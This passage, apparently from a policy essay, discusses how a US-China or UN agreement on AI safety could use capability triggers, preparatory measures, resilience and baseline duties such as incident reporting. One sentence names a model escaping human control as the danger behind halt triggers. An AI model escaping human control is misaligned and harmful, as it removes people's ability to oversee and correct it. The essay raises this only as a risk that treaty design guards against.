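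China's stated position suits a UN process better than a club of Western governments and companies. When a reporter asked whether dialogue between China and the United States would be enough, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) adds that China is willing to keep talking to the United States directly. A broad UN agreement would give China more potential allies, but its triggers would likely be weaker because more states would have to agree to them.

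### Political objections

Each power fears that the other will use safety to gain an advantage. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain Chinese technology, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Chinese officials have seen Washington cite national security to justify blacklists and export controls. The columnist wants the AI talks kept separate from economic competition, but the first round was part of trade negotiations.

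The Trump administration mainly worries about losing America's lead in AI. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, and in Shenzhen he again rejected strong regulation. His administration has instead favored voluntary steps at home, such as leading developers' agreement to hire outside safety auditors. Companies can agree to such steps quickly, but they can also back out when the steps become expensive, so voluntary promises give Beijing little assurance.

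Some supporters of cooperation think binding limits should wait. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts, with red lines and release restrictions only after a gradual process has restored some trust. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can make the race safer without slowing it, and that Washington has a security interest in doing so even if it doesn't trust Beijing.

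This advice is sensible for inspections and halts, which could fail badly between governments that have never worked together on AI. But while the experts build trust, the governments also learn who would lose from each rule, which removes some of the uncertainty that could have helped them agree. They could reduce this problem by agreeing now on how to choose triggers and share the costs, then setting the exact levels after they have calibrated their tests together.

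The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 asked for the means to slow AI development. Governments can accept preparing those means more easily than slowing down at once, because they can support preparation without agreeing that the danger has arrived. Preparation also makes measures ready for a later trigger to activate. But a rival state may see it as the start of a pause aimed at it, particularly if the leading companies help design the measures. Those companies know the most about the technology, but they also have an interest in rules that they can meet more easily than their competitors can.

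Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how soon the effects arrive will depend more on human and organizational change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. If they are right, a capability trigger could fire well before society faced the corresponding danger, and a halt would be harder to justify.

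Resilience also has a political advantage, since a country that secures its hospitals against cyberattacks benefits even if its rival does nothing. A treaty could therefore use early capability triggers to start defensive work, and limit development only if stronger evidence emerged. Defenses would do less against a model that escaped human control, or against a danger that spread faster than institutions could adapt. The case for a halt trigger rests mainly on such dangers.

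### Does a trigger license everything below it?

Any trigger separates conduct that activates a duty from conduct that doesn't. If a treaty requires tests for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer planning a run of 9 × 10²⁵ may take the treaty as permission. Governments could do the same on a larger scale, telling worried voters that no further action is needed because no trigger has been met. This would be a serious drawback if the triggers were too high or missed an important danger.

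The usual reply is that the lowest steps of a ladder can carry duties from the start. For example:

| Situation | Duties that apply |
|---|---|
| Any advanced model, before a trigger fires | Keep records, report serious incidents and protect people who raise concerns |
| A model nears a dangerous ability | Joint tests and preparation of the next safeguards |
| A model reaches the trigger | The safeguard or halt agreed in advance |

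The treaty could also provide that meeting its minimum duties is no defense when a developer ignores an obvious danger, and that any state may adopt stricter rules at home. The general duty suggested earlier, modeled on the chemical weapons ban, would cover some dangers that the triggers miss.

These duties weaken one of the arguments for early agreement, because the treaty would impose burdens before any trigger fired. Negotiators could limit the burden by starting with duties that many developers already have. Developers covered by European or Californian law must already report serious incidents, so a similar treaty duty would add little work for them. It would add more for developers in countries without such laws, and their governments may ask for help or more time. Those requests would probably be easier to negotiate than who must halt first.
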